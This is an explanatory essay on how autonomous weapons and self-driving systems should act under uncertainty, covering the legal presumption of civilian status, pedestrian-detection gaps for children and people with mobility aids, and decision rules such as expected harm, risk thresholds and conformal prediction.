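A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities, and it is often unclear whether someone is doing so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that attackers must presume civilian status where there is doubt. Grimal and Pollard (2020) reject this view, arguing that following the ICRC's guidance would sometimes give civilian objects more protection than human combatants.

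The United States has not ratified the protocol, and its military long denied that it was bound by any such presumption. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of Articles of War posts published by West Point's Lieber Institute. Another post in the series quotes the manual's earlier position that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law. Presumably, the reasoning was that it would reward fighters for posing as civilians.

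The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on precautions for verifying targets. But the Pentagon stressed that commanders could still act at "the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

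The new wording is close to Article 50(1), but it does not specify how strong the information must be. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a military lawyer objects that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that an adviser cannot tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. A later part of the critique disputes the claim of Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser, that the presumption already reflected US practice. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also finds a significant change in legal interpretation but confusion about how to carry it out.

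The 2023 presumption still appears to be in force, though the political commitment behind it looks weaker. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States helped found a group on civilian protection but sent no delegation when the group met at NATO headquarters in September.

### Can a machine apply the presumption?

In one sense, this is easy. A designer can program a weapon to hold fire unless the estimated probability that a person is a lawful target exceeds some threshold:

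fire only if P(lawful target | evidence) > t

The military lawyer's complaint then becomes a practical problem, because somebody has to choose t and the law doesn't specify a value. A commander can apply an unstated standard that changes from day to day. Writing down t at least lets others examine it, an advantage of machines that their critics tend to overlook.

Estimating the probability is harder. In a town of 10,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, a system that recognised 95% of fighters and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians. About five in six of the people it flagged would be civilians. If a weapon treated every flag as 95% certain, the presumption would never apply, because it applies only when there is doubt. The Patriot software had the same weakness. The Tornado met all of the software's criteria, the software indicated no uncertainty, and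 the crew raised no doubt.

A camera also cannot detect legal status directly. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what it means in law, and confirming that the target is the person or object assessed. Software might detect a man carrying a rifle and track him accurately through a crowd, but whether he is a fighter, a guard at a clinic or a farmer depends on what he is doing and why. A fighter who surrenders becomes protected even though he still looks much the same.

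The ICRC (2025) argues in a position paper that the law requires context-specific assessments, which are difficult to make because of how autonomous weapons function. The ICRC (2026) adds that compliance is especially hard when the targets are people, because their status can change rapidly before a strike.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers also misjudge people, often because they are frightened or exhausted, and that an uncrewed machine can wait because it has no crew to protect. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, took up the legal debate after Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012 against what it called killer robots. The argument about waiting is good for a drone that risks only itself, but weaker for a system like Patriot, which protects people who may die if it holds fire. Extra time also helps only if the machine can use it to learn something relevant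 to the person's status.

Sari argues that commanders cannot fully meet their legal duty before launching the weapon, even by sending it only where they expect no civilians, because the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, which may not be known until later. The machine or somebody supervising it must then make the remaining checks. There may be little left to check in open sea or against an incoming missile, but there is a great deal in a town.

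Requiring a person to confirm each target would return the legal judgement to someone capable of making it, but the Patriot crew also had the final say over the launch. Confirmation can count as verification only if the person has time to look for evidence the software did not use and can stop the attack if they find it.

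## Who is most likely to be missed or misread?

In the autonomous weapon example, every civilian had the same 5% chance of a wrong label, but real systems make more errors about some people than others. In tests on street images, research detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults, while differences by sex and skin tone were smaller and less consistent. Posture, hidden legs and mobility aids also affect detection, and some people fit none of the software's categories.

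### How the gaps arise

Training adjusts a detector to reduce its total error over a set of images. If a group rarely appears in those images, the detector has few examples to learn from, and its mistakes about that group add little to the total. The 2025 survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* warns that driving datasets often under-represent children and people with disabilities.

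These two effects of rarity have different remedies. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, trained a detector on images with about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians. They then repeated the training with the same images but gave errors about darker-skinned pedestrians three times the weight. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned pedestrians, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

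Small or distant people are easier to miss because they fill fewer pixels in a camera image. A child 1.2 metres tall looks as tall at 40 metres as a 1.8-metre adult does at 60. If a detector can only recognise people who appear at least that tall, a car travelling at 30 mph will recognise the child about a second and a half later than the adult. Lidar also collects less data from smaller people. If its laser lines are 0.2 degrees apart, about ten of them hit the adult at 50 metres and about seven hit the child.

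Darkness makes cameras less reliable for everyone, though not equally.

### Age, sex and skin tone

Pedestrian detectors have performed worse on children than on adults in repeated tests. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 detectors tested missed children more often, though most of those detectors used older techniques.

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and sex, and the team used existing skin-tone labels for one dataset. The table gives the average percentage of people the detectors missed, as reported in the final version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025).

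| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |

Across day and night combined, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, even though only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children.

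More accurate detectors did not have a smaller gap between the miss rates for children and adults. PRNet, the least accurate on adults, missed 45% of them and 61% of children. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the rate. Replacing PRNet with Faster R-CNN would make children much safer but increase their disadvantage relative to adults.

Li and colleagues suggest that size may explain the gap, since children and missed pedestrians both tend to occupy small areas of the image. This is plausible, but researchers would need to compare children with adults who look equally small to separate the effect of size from that of having few children in the training data.

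During the day, the detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate. At night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

The skin-tone result shows that early findings can be unreliable. The first version of the study reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised that figure and attributed it to unbalanced training images. In the final version, detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.4 points more often on average, a difference that is not statistically significant.

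Wilson and colleagues had earlier found a gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people that depended on how closely the detector's box had to match the person. With a strict requirement, average precision was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. With a looser requirement, it was 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were therefore finding both groups about equally well but outlining darker-skinned people less precisely. The test set contained only 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that the score for that group could be off by 17 points. Confirming a true gap of five points would have required about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

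*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports no systematic difference by gender or race for YOLOv11, a newer detector, but the project used it to label photographs from the web, where people are usually easier to detect than on a dark street. The evidence for a general skin-tone gap is weak, though a gap remains possible in particular conditions, especially at night, where the samples are small. The evidence of a gap for children is much stronger, but it comes from eight detectors dating from about 2015 to 2021, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

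### Posture and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It classified people by posture and by which joints were hidden, and did not compare age, sex or skin tone. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians.

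| Comparison | Extra misses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden rather than visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together rather than apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side rather than from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side rather than from the front | 3.0 |
| Arms straight rather than at least one sharply bent | 4.9 |

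The detectors were weaker at spotting people who were side-on or whose legs were hidden. A person crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on, and a parked car hides the legs of a person stepping out from behind it. These are two of the situations where missing someone is most dangerous.

Rarity does not explain all of these gaps. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them at a higher rate than those with a bent arm. Perhaps a bent arm makes a person's outline more distinctive. People often bend their arms to carry something, use a phone or push a cart, so the man with the handcart may be somewhat easier to detect. But the researchers measured the angle of the elbow, not the load, and a large load may hide the legs.

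Newer detectors did not always perform more evenly across pedestrians. Hiding the left ankle added about 33 percentage points to the miss rate of the largest YOLOv12 model, but only six to that of Cascade R-CNN, an older design trained on pedestrians. Extra training on pedestrians cut the increase for the smaller YOLOv12 model from 33 points to 21. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the largest YOLOv12 model's miss rate from 5.5% to 51.3%, and widened the gap between people with legs together and legs apart from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Designers who raise a threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore also widen the differences between groups.

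### Wheelchairs, canes and missing categories

Most driving datasets were not designed to measure how well detectors recognise wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, note that datasets such as KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. They recorded their own images, trained seven detectors on nine categories of pedestrian and tested them mostly on footage from a session they had not used for training. The figures below are average precision for YOLOX, the best detector overall, using the looser requirement for how closely predicted boxes must match the labelled ones.

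| Category | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 88.9 |
| Person in a wheelchair and the person pushing it, as a group | 98.3 |
| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 66.2 |
| Person walking with a walker | 46.9 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 |
| Person with a cane | 16.2 |

Wheelchair users need not be hard to detect if a detector has a category for them and enough examples. The very low score for cane users came largely from the detectors confusing them with other pedestrians. A car would still brake for a mislabeled cane user, but it might overestimate their walking speed. Of these measurements, the low score for people pushing empty wheelchairs is the closest to the case of the man with the handcart. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 61.3 on that category.

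These scores may be too favourable for real streets. The people in the images were graduate students acting out the roles in a car park on a single day, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole. A detector trained without these categories could also do much worse.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested whether deep learning models could tell types of wheelchair apart, so that automated vehicles could accommodate their users. The models did well on 467 clear images but worse when the researchers strongly blurred the images.

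A flawed list of categories can produce errors even in an easy image. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes a classifier that had "person" and "artifact" as separate options. It correctly chose "person" for 94% of about 200,000 photographs of faces, but was wrong for 69% of the women wearing hats. It often chose "artifact", probably because it was responding to the hat. Either label is defensible for a picture of a person in a hat, but a car that relied on the label "artifact" would not stop.

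The best-known example of this problem on a road is Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's software variously labelled a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" as she pushed her bicycle. Her case shows that such an error can happen, but not how often it happens to people pushing things.

Adding a category for every kind of person would give the software more chances to switch between similar labels. The detectors in the Montreal car park, for example, often confused wheelchair users with people using walkers. It is safer to group the detailed labels under a broad one, such as "person", and make the decision to brake depend on the broad label. The software can then classify someone as a person with high confidence even when it can't identify their equipment.

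### Objects that fit no category

No list can include everything that might appear on a road. One approach is to recognise that an object is unfamiliar. This is harder than it sounds, because many classifiers convert their raw scores, z, into probabilities with a formula that always adds up to 1:

probability of category i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores for pedestrian, vehicle and bicycle are 5, 2 and 1. The formula gives a probability of about 94% for pedestrian. Because it uses only the differences between the scores, it gives the same probability when the scores are 1, −2 and −3, although the object then matches every category much less well.

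Engineers can detect unfamiliar objects by checking the network's raw scores, or by comparing its internal description of an object with its descriptions of the training examples. They can also train it on a varied set of unusual objects labelled "other". These methods fail when something new resembles something known, such as a statue that looks like a pedestrian. They can also wrongly flag an ordinary person in an unusual pose as unfamiliar.

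A more basic failure occurs earlier, during detection. Training images are usually labeled only for the listed categories, and the training process often treats everything else as background. The detector may therefore learn to ignore unlisted objects, so later checks for unfamiliar objects never receive them. Other detectors score each category separately, but they can also miss an object whose score falls below the threshold in every category.

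The alternative is to avoid anything solid without having to classify it. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and uses lidar or camera depth estimates to work out which ones contain something above the road surface. The planner then keeps the car out of those cells. A man with a handcart, a wheelchair user and a fallen wardrobe would all count as obstacles, even if the classifier had no suitable label for them.

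This method can mistake steam, spray and tall grass for obstacles, and it can miss glass, thin poles and very dark surfaces because they may return little light. Someone lying in the road may rise only 25 centimetres above it, so at 50 metres only one or two of the laser lines in the earlier example would hit them. If engineers filter out small groups of points to avoid braking for spray, they may filter out that person too.

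An occupied cell also does not directly show what an object will do next. The software can estimate speed by following occupied cells over time, but the cells do not show that a stationary child is more likely to start moving than a stationary bin. They also do not show how serious a collision would be, which is why Waymo's software needed a damage score for the utility pole in Phoenix. Obstacle avoidance is a good fallback when the software has no category for an object, and it works best when the planner assumes that the object might move.

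### From unequal detection to unequal injury

The studies of unequal detection described here ran research software on recorded images and did not test deployed vehicles. A robotaxi, by contrast, may combine cameras, lidar and radar and follow a person over many readings. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study of eight detectors, says in The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems* that manufacturers do not release details of their software. The track test that recreated the Tempe crash used a production Volvo but only one kind of dummy, so it could not compare groups.

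Even if a deployed car had the same detection gap, the gap in injuries could be larger or smaller:

injuries = encounters × chance of a late detection or miss × chance that this leads to a collision × chance that the collision injures

Suppose a car takes five readings in half a second, with the miss rates that Li and colleagues found for single images, 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a person all five times is 0.439⁵, or 1.6%, for a child and 0.238⁵, or 0.08%, for an adult. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than two, but the child is about 20 times as likely as the adult to be missed all five times. In practice the misses would not be independent, because the detector may miss the same coat against the same wall every time. Tests on single images therefore cannot establish the size of the gap on the road.

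Whether a late detection matters depends heavily on speed. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph can brake at 7 m/s² and a child appears 15 metres ahead. If the software detects the child at once, the car stops after about 13 metres. If detection takes half a second longer, the car hits the child at about 18 mph. At 20 mph, the car would stop in time even with the delay. A planner that slows the car near parked vehicles can therefore keep unequal detection from causing unequal injuries, at least in cases like this one.

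People who walk slowly are also exposed to traffic for longer, and may still be in the road when the signal changes. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) proposes a camera system that extends the crossing time for them, and reports that it reduced the number left stranded by 71.4%. Such a system could reduce injuries to people who use mobility aids even if no car's detector improves.

Several of these factors probably raise the risk for children. They are harder to detect than adults, parked cars hide them more easily, and they may run out with little warning. Unless a company has evidence to the contrary, it is reasonable to expect that each encounter is riskier for a child. But the detection studies cannot show that robotaxis injure more children than human drivers do, since human drivers also have trouble noticing a small child between parked cars.

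Inequality can also arise after the software has detected everyone. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language models of the kind some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They were motivated partly by a finding that Black pedestrians in the US waited 32% longer for drivers to yield. The team used an AI model to describe street images in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and kept 3,157 descriptions after checking them by hand. They then added details about the pedestrian, such as sex or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

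Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not described, but for only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of people described as paralysed and for more than 99% of every other disability group. The larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences between groups were not significant.

The result for paralysed people may reflect a confusing description rather than simple prejudice, since a model given a scene in which a paralysed person is about to walk across the road may infer that the person will not move. That explanation does not cover the lower rate for women. None of these models was driving a deployed car, and a camera would not supply such explicit descriptions. The researchers also tested models that work directly from images, and those often failed to stop for anyone. LLaVA-NeXT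 typically chose to stop in about 1% of the scenes where it had itself judged that stopping was necessary, which is a far more serious fault than any difference between groups.

Other researchers want cars to deliberately take personal characteristics into account. *VLM-VPI* (2026) proposes software that estimates whether a pedestrian is a child, an adult or a senior and adjusts the car's braking to the risks for that age group. This could help offset children's greater vulnerability, but only for children the software detects and labels correctly.

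## How should a system act when it does not know who is affected?

Software that brakes earlier for children helps only the children it recognises, and a car often has to act before it has identified what is ahead. Suppose it detects something low and pale in its lane at dusk, and its classifier gives a 3% probability that the object is a person and 97% that it is a plastic bag. If the planner receives only the top label, the car will drive over the object. The label is probably right, but the decision is bad, because running over a person is so much worse than slowing for a bag that a 3% chance should change what the car does.

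### Weighing the harm under every label

The alternative is to choose the action with the least expected harm:

expected harm of an action = Σ P(label) × harm of the action if that label is right

The sum includes every label, so the planner needs the classifier's full list of probabilities. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best action may suit a less probable label. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

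It also helps to add up the probabilities of all the labels that describe people. If the probabilities are 0.4 for a vehicle, 0.35 for a pedestrian and 0.25 for a cyclist, the top label is "vehicle", but there is a 60% chance that someone unprotected is in the road.

With two labels and two actions, the formula reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that the thing is a person, F the cost of a false alarm (stopping for a bag) and M the cost of a miss (driving into a person), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping then has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and driving on has one of pM. Stopping is better when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

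p > F / (F + M)

A planner that acts on the more likely label stops only when p, the probability that the object is a person, is above 0.5. That threshold would be right only if hitting a person and stopping for a bag were equally bad. If the harm of hitting a person is set at 1,000 and the harm of stopping for a bag at 5, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.005.

### A person or a bag

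A real car can also slow down without stopping. The costs below are invented.

| Action | Cost if it is a person | Cost if it is a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ease off | 100 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 5 |

Weighting each cost by its probability gives the expected harm.

| Probability of a person | Drive on | Ease off | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 5.0 | Drive on |
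| 1% | 10 | 1.99 | 4.95 | Ease off |
| 10% | 100 | 10.9 | 4.5 | Brake hard |
| 40% | 400 | 40.6 | 3.0 | Brake hard |

"Bag" is the most likely label in every row, so a planner that acted on the top label would drive on each time. At 40%, driving on has an expected harm of 400, compared with 3 for braking.

Applying the threshold formula to each increase in caution gives the exact switching points. Easing off instead of driving on raises the loss by 1 if the object is a bag and lowers it by 900 if it is a person, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/901, or about 0.0011. Braking hard instead of easing off raises the loss by another 4 for a bag and lowers it by another 100 for a person, so it is worthwhile when p is above 4/104, or about 0.038. Easing off is best between those two values.

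The middle option makes the car more responsive and smoother, because the car can react to lower probabilities and brake hard only for higher ones. Without this option, the car would ignore any probability below 0.005 and brake hard for anything above.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, an easy mistake to make in tables like the first one. In a well-known set of loan data, refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1 and refusing one who would have defaulted costs 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. The table above has a similar flaw. Whatever is ahead, hard braking jolts the passengers and risks a rear-end crash, so its cost should arguably be 5 in both columns. The correction barely matters here because it only moves the upper switching point from 0.038 to 0.040.

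The relative size of the numbers in the table matters much more. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the switching points unchanged, but multiplying only the harms to a person by ten lowers those points to about 0.00011 and 0.004. Someone has to decide how many needless slowdowns are worth accepting to avoid hitting one person.

### What the rule needs from the probabilities

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that if a classifier is calibrated across all its labels, minimising expected harm is the best policy for a planner that knows only the classifier's probabilities. The planner's forecast of harm will also match the actual harm on average.

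This guarantee does not ensure that a classifier can tell people from other objects. A classifier that gave every object in the road a 1% chance of being a person would be perfectly calibrated if 1% of them were people, but it would be useless because the car in the example would slow down for everything.

The small probabilities assigned to "person" matter most here and are the hardest to check. As Simeone notes, the most common measure of calibration error covers only the most likely label. With three or more labels, it can't show whether the 3% given to "person" is accurate. Checking very small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Among objects with a true one-in-a-thousand chance of being a person, testers would need about 10,000 to expect ten people.

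As with the eagle scores at the Manzana wind farm, a probability that is right in one place can be wrong in another. Elkan derives a correction that changes the starting odds but keeps the strength of the evidence. Suppose engineers trained a classifier on unclear objects of which 10% were people, and it gives a new object a 2% chance of being one. On a freeway where only one unclear object in 1,000 is a person, the same evidence implies about 0.02%, and the car should drive on. Outside a school where 30% are people, it implies about 7%, and the car should brake hard. The correction assumes that people and bags look the same in both places, which is doubtful if the people outside the school are mostly children.

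When a classifier ranks objects well but its scores are not true probabilities, designers can look for a threshold by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes trying each possible threshold on test data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. How well that threshold works on the road depends on how closely the test data match road conditions.

### What an 89% threshold implies about eagles

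The threshold formula also works backwards. If a system acts only above a threshold t, and its designers chose t to minimise expected harm, then

false-alarm cost / miss cost = t / (1 − t)

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives an example in which false alarms are four times as bad as misses, so the threshold should be 0.8. The camera system at Manzana used a threshold of 89%, which weighted a needless stop about eight times as heavily as a missed eagle (0.89/0.11 ≈ 8), provided its scores were calibrated.

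That would be a strange priority for a system meant to protect eagles, but the scores were far from calibrated, since only 14% of the stop orders were for eagles. If birds that barely passed the threshold were eagles no more often than that, the system accepted at least six needless stops among them for each useful one. The threshold would then imply that a missed eagle was at least six times as bad as a needless stop, which reverses the priority.

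An eagle that the system misses would also usually survive. Of the stop orders for eagles that Duerr and colleagues counted, only about one in 65 involved a bird that entered the area swept by the blades. Because the stops were virtual, this is roughly how often an eagle would have been in danger without a stop. Even if the scores were calibrated and all of those eagles would have died, the 8-to-1 ratio would make an eagle's death about eight times as bad as a needless stop.

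The formula also assumes a single decision, but the cameras assessed each bird about once a second. A high threshold is less dangerous if an eagle has many chances to pass it. The operator may have chosen 89% without comparing these losses, so the ratio is only what the threshold would imply under ideal conditions and is weak evidence of how much anyone valued eagles.

### Guarding against the worst case

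Majumdar and Pavone (2017) criticise minimising expected harm. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, they ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car's average behaviour is not to crash. Designers can make such a system more cautious by assigning higher penalties to disasters, but Majumdar and Pavone worry that this leads to repeated tinkering and that careless choices can make a robot behave irrationally.

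At the other extreme, a planner can choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This requires no probabilities, only a list of what the object might be. In the example, the worst outcomes are 1,000 for driving on, 100 for easing off and 5 for braking hard, so the car would brake hard for every bag that could conceivably be a person. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) makes a similar point, that a robot crossing rubble may find no acceptable path.

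The worst-case rule also gives poor guidance when every action could end in disaster. If hard braking might cause a fatal rear-end crash, the planner has to compare two possible deaths without considering that one is far less likely. The rule works best when the safe action has little downside, as when a parked car waits ten seconds because something may be underneath it.

A compromise is to average the harm over only the worst few per cent of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Using the worst 5%, the switching points in the example fall from 0.0011 and 0.038 to about 0.00006 and 0.002, which makes the car roughly 20 times as sensitive to the chance of a person. Majumdar and Pavone favour measures of this kind, and note that international banking supervisors adopted conditional value at risk for market risk. The measure still relies on the classifier's probabilities, and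 because the switching points are lower, small probabilities must be even better calibrated.

### Capping the probability of a collision

Many planners look for the quickest or smoothest path that keeps the probability of a collision below a set limit, which engineers call a chance constraint. This is sensible because it makes a robot leave more room when an obstacle's position is less certain. In an example from *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), a robot must stay at least 1.72 metres from an obstacle whose position is very uncertain, but only 0.86 metres when the variance of that position is a tenth as large.

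A simple cap on the chance of a collision does not account for what the car might hit. If a 1% limit covers every collision, the car must avoid a bag as strictly as a person. If the limit covers only people, the car may drive on when there is a 0.9% chance of hitting one. In the example, driving on has an expected harm of 9, while easing off would reduce it to 1.9.

Small permitted risks also add up. If a fleet had 1,000 encounters a day, each with the maximum permitted collision risk of one in 10,000, it would have a collision every ten days on average. Sometimes no available path meets the limit, so the planner needs another rule for choosing the least bad one.

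Worse information can also make the calculated risk fall, a problem called probability dilution. Suppose a car's path is two metres wide and the software estimates that a person is standing three metres from the path's centre line. The table gives the probability that the person is in the path, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Standard deviation of the position error | Calculated probability |
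|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2% |
| 3 metres | 16% |
| 20 metres | 4% |

With a cap of 5%, the car would drive on in the first case, stop in the second, and drive on in the third, where it can barely locate the person. The calculation spreads the probability over such a wide area that little of it falls in the car's path.

In satellite tracking, poor data can make a collision appear less likely. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) analyses this problem and proves that any method that expresses ignorance as an ordinary probability distribution will sometimes give high confidence to false statements, such as "these satellites will miss each other". *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated robot, which moved faster among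 pedestrians when its software overstated the uncertainty of both its position and theirs.

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite that has, say, a 95% chance of containing it, and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. Under the same rule, the car would brake whenever the range of likely positions for the person reaches the car's path. That range grows as the data get worse, so the car would stop in both the second and third cases. The drawback is more braking, because the rule counts any overlap, however slight.

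### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

1. Engineers collect 999 labelled objects that the classifier has not trained on. For each, they record one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, so a high number means a bad prediction.
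2. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the 950th. Suppose it is 0.98.
3. For each new object, the software keeps every label for which the same calculation gives 0.98 or less. In other words, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 2%.

An object with a 99% probability of being a car gets the single label "car". The pale object in the road gets two labels, "bag" and "person". The man with the handcart gets three labels, "pedestrian" (50%), "bicycle" (30%) and "other" (20%). If new objects resemble the 999 calibration objects, these sets of labels will contain the right one at least 95% of the time on average.

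A prediction set lists possible labels without ranking them by likelihood, so a planner that has only the set must prepare for the worst label in it. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that this is the right approach for anyone who wants the best outcome they can guarantee with, say, 95% probability. Calibrated probabilities suit those who want the best average outcome.

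For a car, the 95% guarantee can be both too strict and too lax. At a 3% chance of a person, the planner would brake hard even though easing off has a lower expected harm, because the set includes "person" without showing whether the chance is 3% or 40%. With a cut-off of 5% instead of 2%, the set would have left out "person", and the car would have driven on with an expected harm of 30. Simeone explains that such a guarantee limits how often errors happen but not how severe they are.

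The sets can also meet their average target while nearly always leaving out the correct label for one group. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) warns that an average guarantee can produce sets that essentially ignore rare labels. In the Tokyo driving data, where 4% of objects were pedestrians, sets could meet a 95% target without ever including "pedestrian".

Engineers can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each label, using only examples of that label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this method. For a 99% guarantee, the software needs at least 99 labelled examples of wheelchair users before it can rule that label out. With fewer, it must include "wheelchair user" in every set, which is safe but gives the planner no information.

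Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that the coverage guarantee cannot extend to every individual case with limited data unless engineers make assumptions about how the data arise. Their method concentrates on cases where the classifier is confident and wrong, which are also the most dangerous cases for a driving system.

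Sets can also be too large to be useful. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a standard collection of driving images, with a target guarantee of 99%. One method averaged 3.46 labels per object, and another that favours small sets averaged 1.77. Both included the right label more than 99.8% of the time, but the detector's top label was already right more than 99% of the time, so most of the extra labels only added doubt. The team did not run its full procedure on two harder datasets, where class imbalance or unfamiliar scenes would have made the sets larger. Unfamiliar scenes can also invalidate the guarantee, because the new objects no longer resemble those used to set the cut-off.

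### Using more than one rule

A system can apply different rules to different harms. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) proposes a scheme in which designers give each requirement its own risk measure, tolerance and rank. For example, avoiding people might rank first, with its risk measured by the average of the worst outcomes, while comfort might rank last and be measured by the average of all outcomes. Any risk within its tolerance counts as zero, so the system can choose the more comfortable of two paths that are both safe enough.

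Ranking the requirements avoids putting a death and a jolt on the same scale, which many people find the most objectionable part of calculating expected harm. But the ranking is absolute, so once the risk to people exceeds its tolerance, no improvement on a lower-ranked requirement can justify even a tiny increase in that risk. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, which now largely determines how much risk to people the system accepts, as the weights given to different harms did before.

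Expected harm seems the best starting point for most driving decisions because it uses both the probability and the severity of each outcome. The other rules are more useful as safeguards when those estimates are unreliable. A worst-case rule suits precautions that have little downside, and an overlap rule suits cases where positions are very uncertain. Label sets can help when a classifier's scores are badly calibrated but engineers have plenty of relevant test data.

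### Slowing down to learn more

All of these rules treat the decision as final, but a car can decide again a tenth of a second later. Slowing down therefore also gives it time to take more readings.

Suppose the pale thing is 30 metres away and the car can brake at 7 m/s². At 30 mph, the car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it can keep observing for about 1.3 seconds before it must brake. At 20 mph, it needs less than six metres to stop and can observe for about 2.7 seconds. At ten readings a second, it gets about 27 readings instead of 13, ignoring the time it takes to slow down.

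This changes the worked example, which set the penalty for easing off towards a person at 100 by assuming that the car would do nothing more. If the car can still brake after a later reading, the penalty might fall to 10. Easing off is then the best choice when the probability that a person is there is between about 0.001 and 0.29, instead of only up to 0.038. The car can therefore hold off braking hard at much higher probabilities, but only while it has room to stop.

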